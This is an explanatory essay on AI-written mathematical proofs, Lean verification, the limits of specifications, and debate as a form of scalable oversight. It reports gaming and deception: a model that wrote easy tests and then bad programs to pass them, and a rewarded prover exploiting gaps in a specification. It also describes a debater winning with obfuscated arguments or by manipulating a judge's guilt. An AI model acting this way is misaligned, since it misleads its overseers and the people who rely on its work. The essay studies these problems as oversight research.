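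Finding the rule was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a rule this complicated could contain more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point. All of these terms have to cancel, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust than terms. He therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the rule.

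Tao didn't need to make the result any more certain. He wanted to understand why such an unlikely thing exists, so he rebuilt it from simpler parts. Take a linear expression $L$ and a quadratic one $Q$, and multiply them to get a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, so three pairs give the same answer:

$$L_1\times(L_2L_3)=L_2\times(L_1L_3)=L_3\times(L_1L_2)$$

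In the same way, 30 is $2\times15$, $3\times10$ and $5\times6$. If you know only the product, you can't tell which pair it came from, which is why three points end up in the same place. But if you already know roughly which pair it was, and $L$ isn't a factor of $Q$, you can still tell which factor belongs to $L$ when the product changes slightly. With one further condition to fix the scale, you can recover the exact pair, so the rule is reversible close to any starting point.

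The remaining task is to cut down the collection of pairs until it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one cut does this and leads back to Alpöge's formula, apart from trivial changes of variable. He has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this cut works, but most of what looked like a miracle is now explained. This gives mathematicians a starting point for finding more counterexamples.

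*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach and explains which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. So people could check the counterexample on the day it appeared, but understanding it took further work and is still incomplete. AI can help with that work too. Tao, for example, discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm some of his calculations.

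### What a proof checker guarantees

A counterexample is unusually easy to check, because the reader only has to confirm that the claim fails in one case. A proof that something is impossible has to cover every case and can be extremely long.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. It concerns two ways of combining a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom one, they are

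$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc \qquad\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc$$

On a larger grid, both are sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find it quickly. VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's model proved that for an $n\times n$ grid, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

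$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c>0$. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$ if the logarithm is to base 2. However large $k$ is, $c(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually overtakes $k\log n$, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower bound, with $5/4$ in place of $4/3$, and that the best known method takes about $2^n$ steps.

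Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. Mathematicians later adopted it, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself that his own proof was right (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version is about 73,000 lines (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026).

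Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. To be sure of the result, a reader must trust Lean's core program and check that the final statement and its definitions are the intended ones, but can skip the rest of the 73,000 lines. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally require, and it let mathematicians rely on Anthropic's theorem before any of them had worked through the proof.

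The guarantee covers the statement written in Lean, which can differ from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any method needs to solve a standard logic puzzle. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who quotes the paper's exact figure is relying on a claim that Lean hasn't checked.

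No person could replace this kind of check by reading the code. When Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean code came to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take about 200 days.

### Correct but not understood

A person may check every step of a proof without understanding it, even when a human wrote the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that when he was a new graduate student in 1985, his adviser gave him a difficult handwritten manuscript. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He says he really understood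 the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

AI can now produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the unique games conjecture for most of her career. She found the proof impossible to read without AI help, described its main construction as "alien craziness", and thought there might be a more natural one.

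People can sometimes understand new results quickly. Within days of the news about the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof designed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Aaronson could roughly outline both VP ≠ VNP proofs a day after they appeared. But these are some of the most capable readers in the field, and they can't do this for hundreds of results at once.

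If you only want to use a theorem, it may not matter that nobody understands the proof. Understanding it matters more if you want to know whether the same method would solve another problem, or which problem to try next. People who can't judge these questions have to let AI choose what to research as well as do the research.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by testing what authors understand. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* (2026), every submission to the 2027 meeting needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

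STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) gives the organisers' reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anybody cares about it. Researchers also use conferences to learn from each other, and a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

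The rule protects understanding more than correctness, since a poor talk can get a sound proof rejected. An author could also get around it by rehearsing an explanation that AI wrote for her, because reviewers can't interrupt a video to ask questions. The organisers describe their new policies as experiments, and this one probably works better against careless authors than determined ones.

### Somebody has to say what to prove

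Machine-checked proofs are also useful outside mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. This kind of work used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

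A testing team can try a million inputs and miss the one that crashes a program, whereas a proof covers every input it mentions, but nothing else. One of the project's results is that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their inputs don't exceed a set size. This doesn't rule out wrong answers or other kinds of crash.

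So somebody still has to decide which property to prove, and it is easy to ask for too little. Suppose Anna wants a program that puts a guest list in alphabetical order:

| What Anna asks for | A bad program that provably does it |
|---|---|
| The output is in alphabetical order | It returns an empty list |
| The output is also as long as the input | It writes "Aaron" over and over |
| The output also has exactly the same names | It sorts correctly, but takes a year or emails the list to a stranger |

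A proof checker would accept all three programs, because each does exactly what Anna asked. AI could suggest properties she has forgotten, but she has to judge whether the final list captures what she wants. If she rewarded a system for producing programs with valid proofs, a more capable system would be better at finding what she had left out. This resembles the case of the model that learned to write very easy tests and then bad programs that passed them.

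### Advice has no agreed specification

Anna can repair her request because people agree about what a sorted list is, but they disagree about what good advice is and which values an AI system should have.

Suppose Anna's father is becoming forgetful, and she asks an AI system whether he should move into a care home. A program could verify that the fees fit his savings and that the home is within an hour's drive. But the recommendation depends on how much his independence matters compared with his safety. He and Anna may well disagree about that, and either might change their mind if he has a bad fall.

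Somebody could write a formula that gives independence a weight of 0.4 and safety a weight of 0.6. A system could then prove that its recommendation gets the highest possible score. The proof would be valid even if the weights were wrong, so it would not show that the recommendation was good.

Advice about Anna's father is also hard to check because it depends on how fast his memory gets worse, which nobody can prove the way they can prove a theorem from axioms. Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle the matter, because if he moves and is unhappy, Anna still won't know how he would have managed at home. Prover–verifier games made solutions easier to check in school mathematics, but somebody already knew the right answers there, so the games don't help much here.

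Proofs could still limit the harm an AI system does even when nobody can specify its values. For example, developers might prove that the software around the system never sends files to the outside world, even if they can't define good advice. That would make the system safer, but it wouldn't help Anna decide whether to trust the recommendation.

### Letting AI systems argue

Another way to judge work that is too hard for one person is to have two AI systems argue for different answers. A person decides which system won, and the winner earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one, so honesty would be the best way to win.

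Debate can save the judge a lot of work. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes just over a million moves. Suppose two systems have each kept a record of the same attempt, and they disagree about how it ended. The judge asks both where the disks were at the halfway point. If their answers differ, the dispute lies in the first half; otherwise, it lies in the second. Each question halves the part in dispute, so after about 20 questions the systems disagree about the effect of a single move, which the judge can check herself.

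In experiments, debate has helped most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software confirmed were genuine. After a debate, human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither a debate nor the story. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76%.

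This is encouraging, but a judge who hasn't seen a document is in a better position than one who couldn't understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information but less ability. The second situation is closer to what people would face with a superhuman system. Both studies also used models much weaker than those of 2026.

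*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the most serious problem with debate. A dishonest debater can build an argument out of so many plausible steps that even an honest and equally capable opponent can't find the mistake. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, and each seems 99% likely to be right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, yet the opponent can't point to a single step that looks wrong. She can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a good argument. The problem doesn't arise with the Towers of Hanoi, because both sides can work out where every disk should be.

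In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial solution. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent. But the proof assumes that slight changes to these estimates wouldn't overturn the conclusion. It is an open question whether this holds for the long arguments that matter most.

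Debate doesn't supply a missing specification either. Two systems could help Anna by exposing each other's mistakes about the care home's safety record or her father's chances of a fall. But they might agree about every fact and still give opposite advice, because one puts more weight on his independence. Anna would then have to choose between them, and a system with enough information about her could win by emphasizing the true facts that made her feel most guilty.
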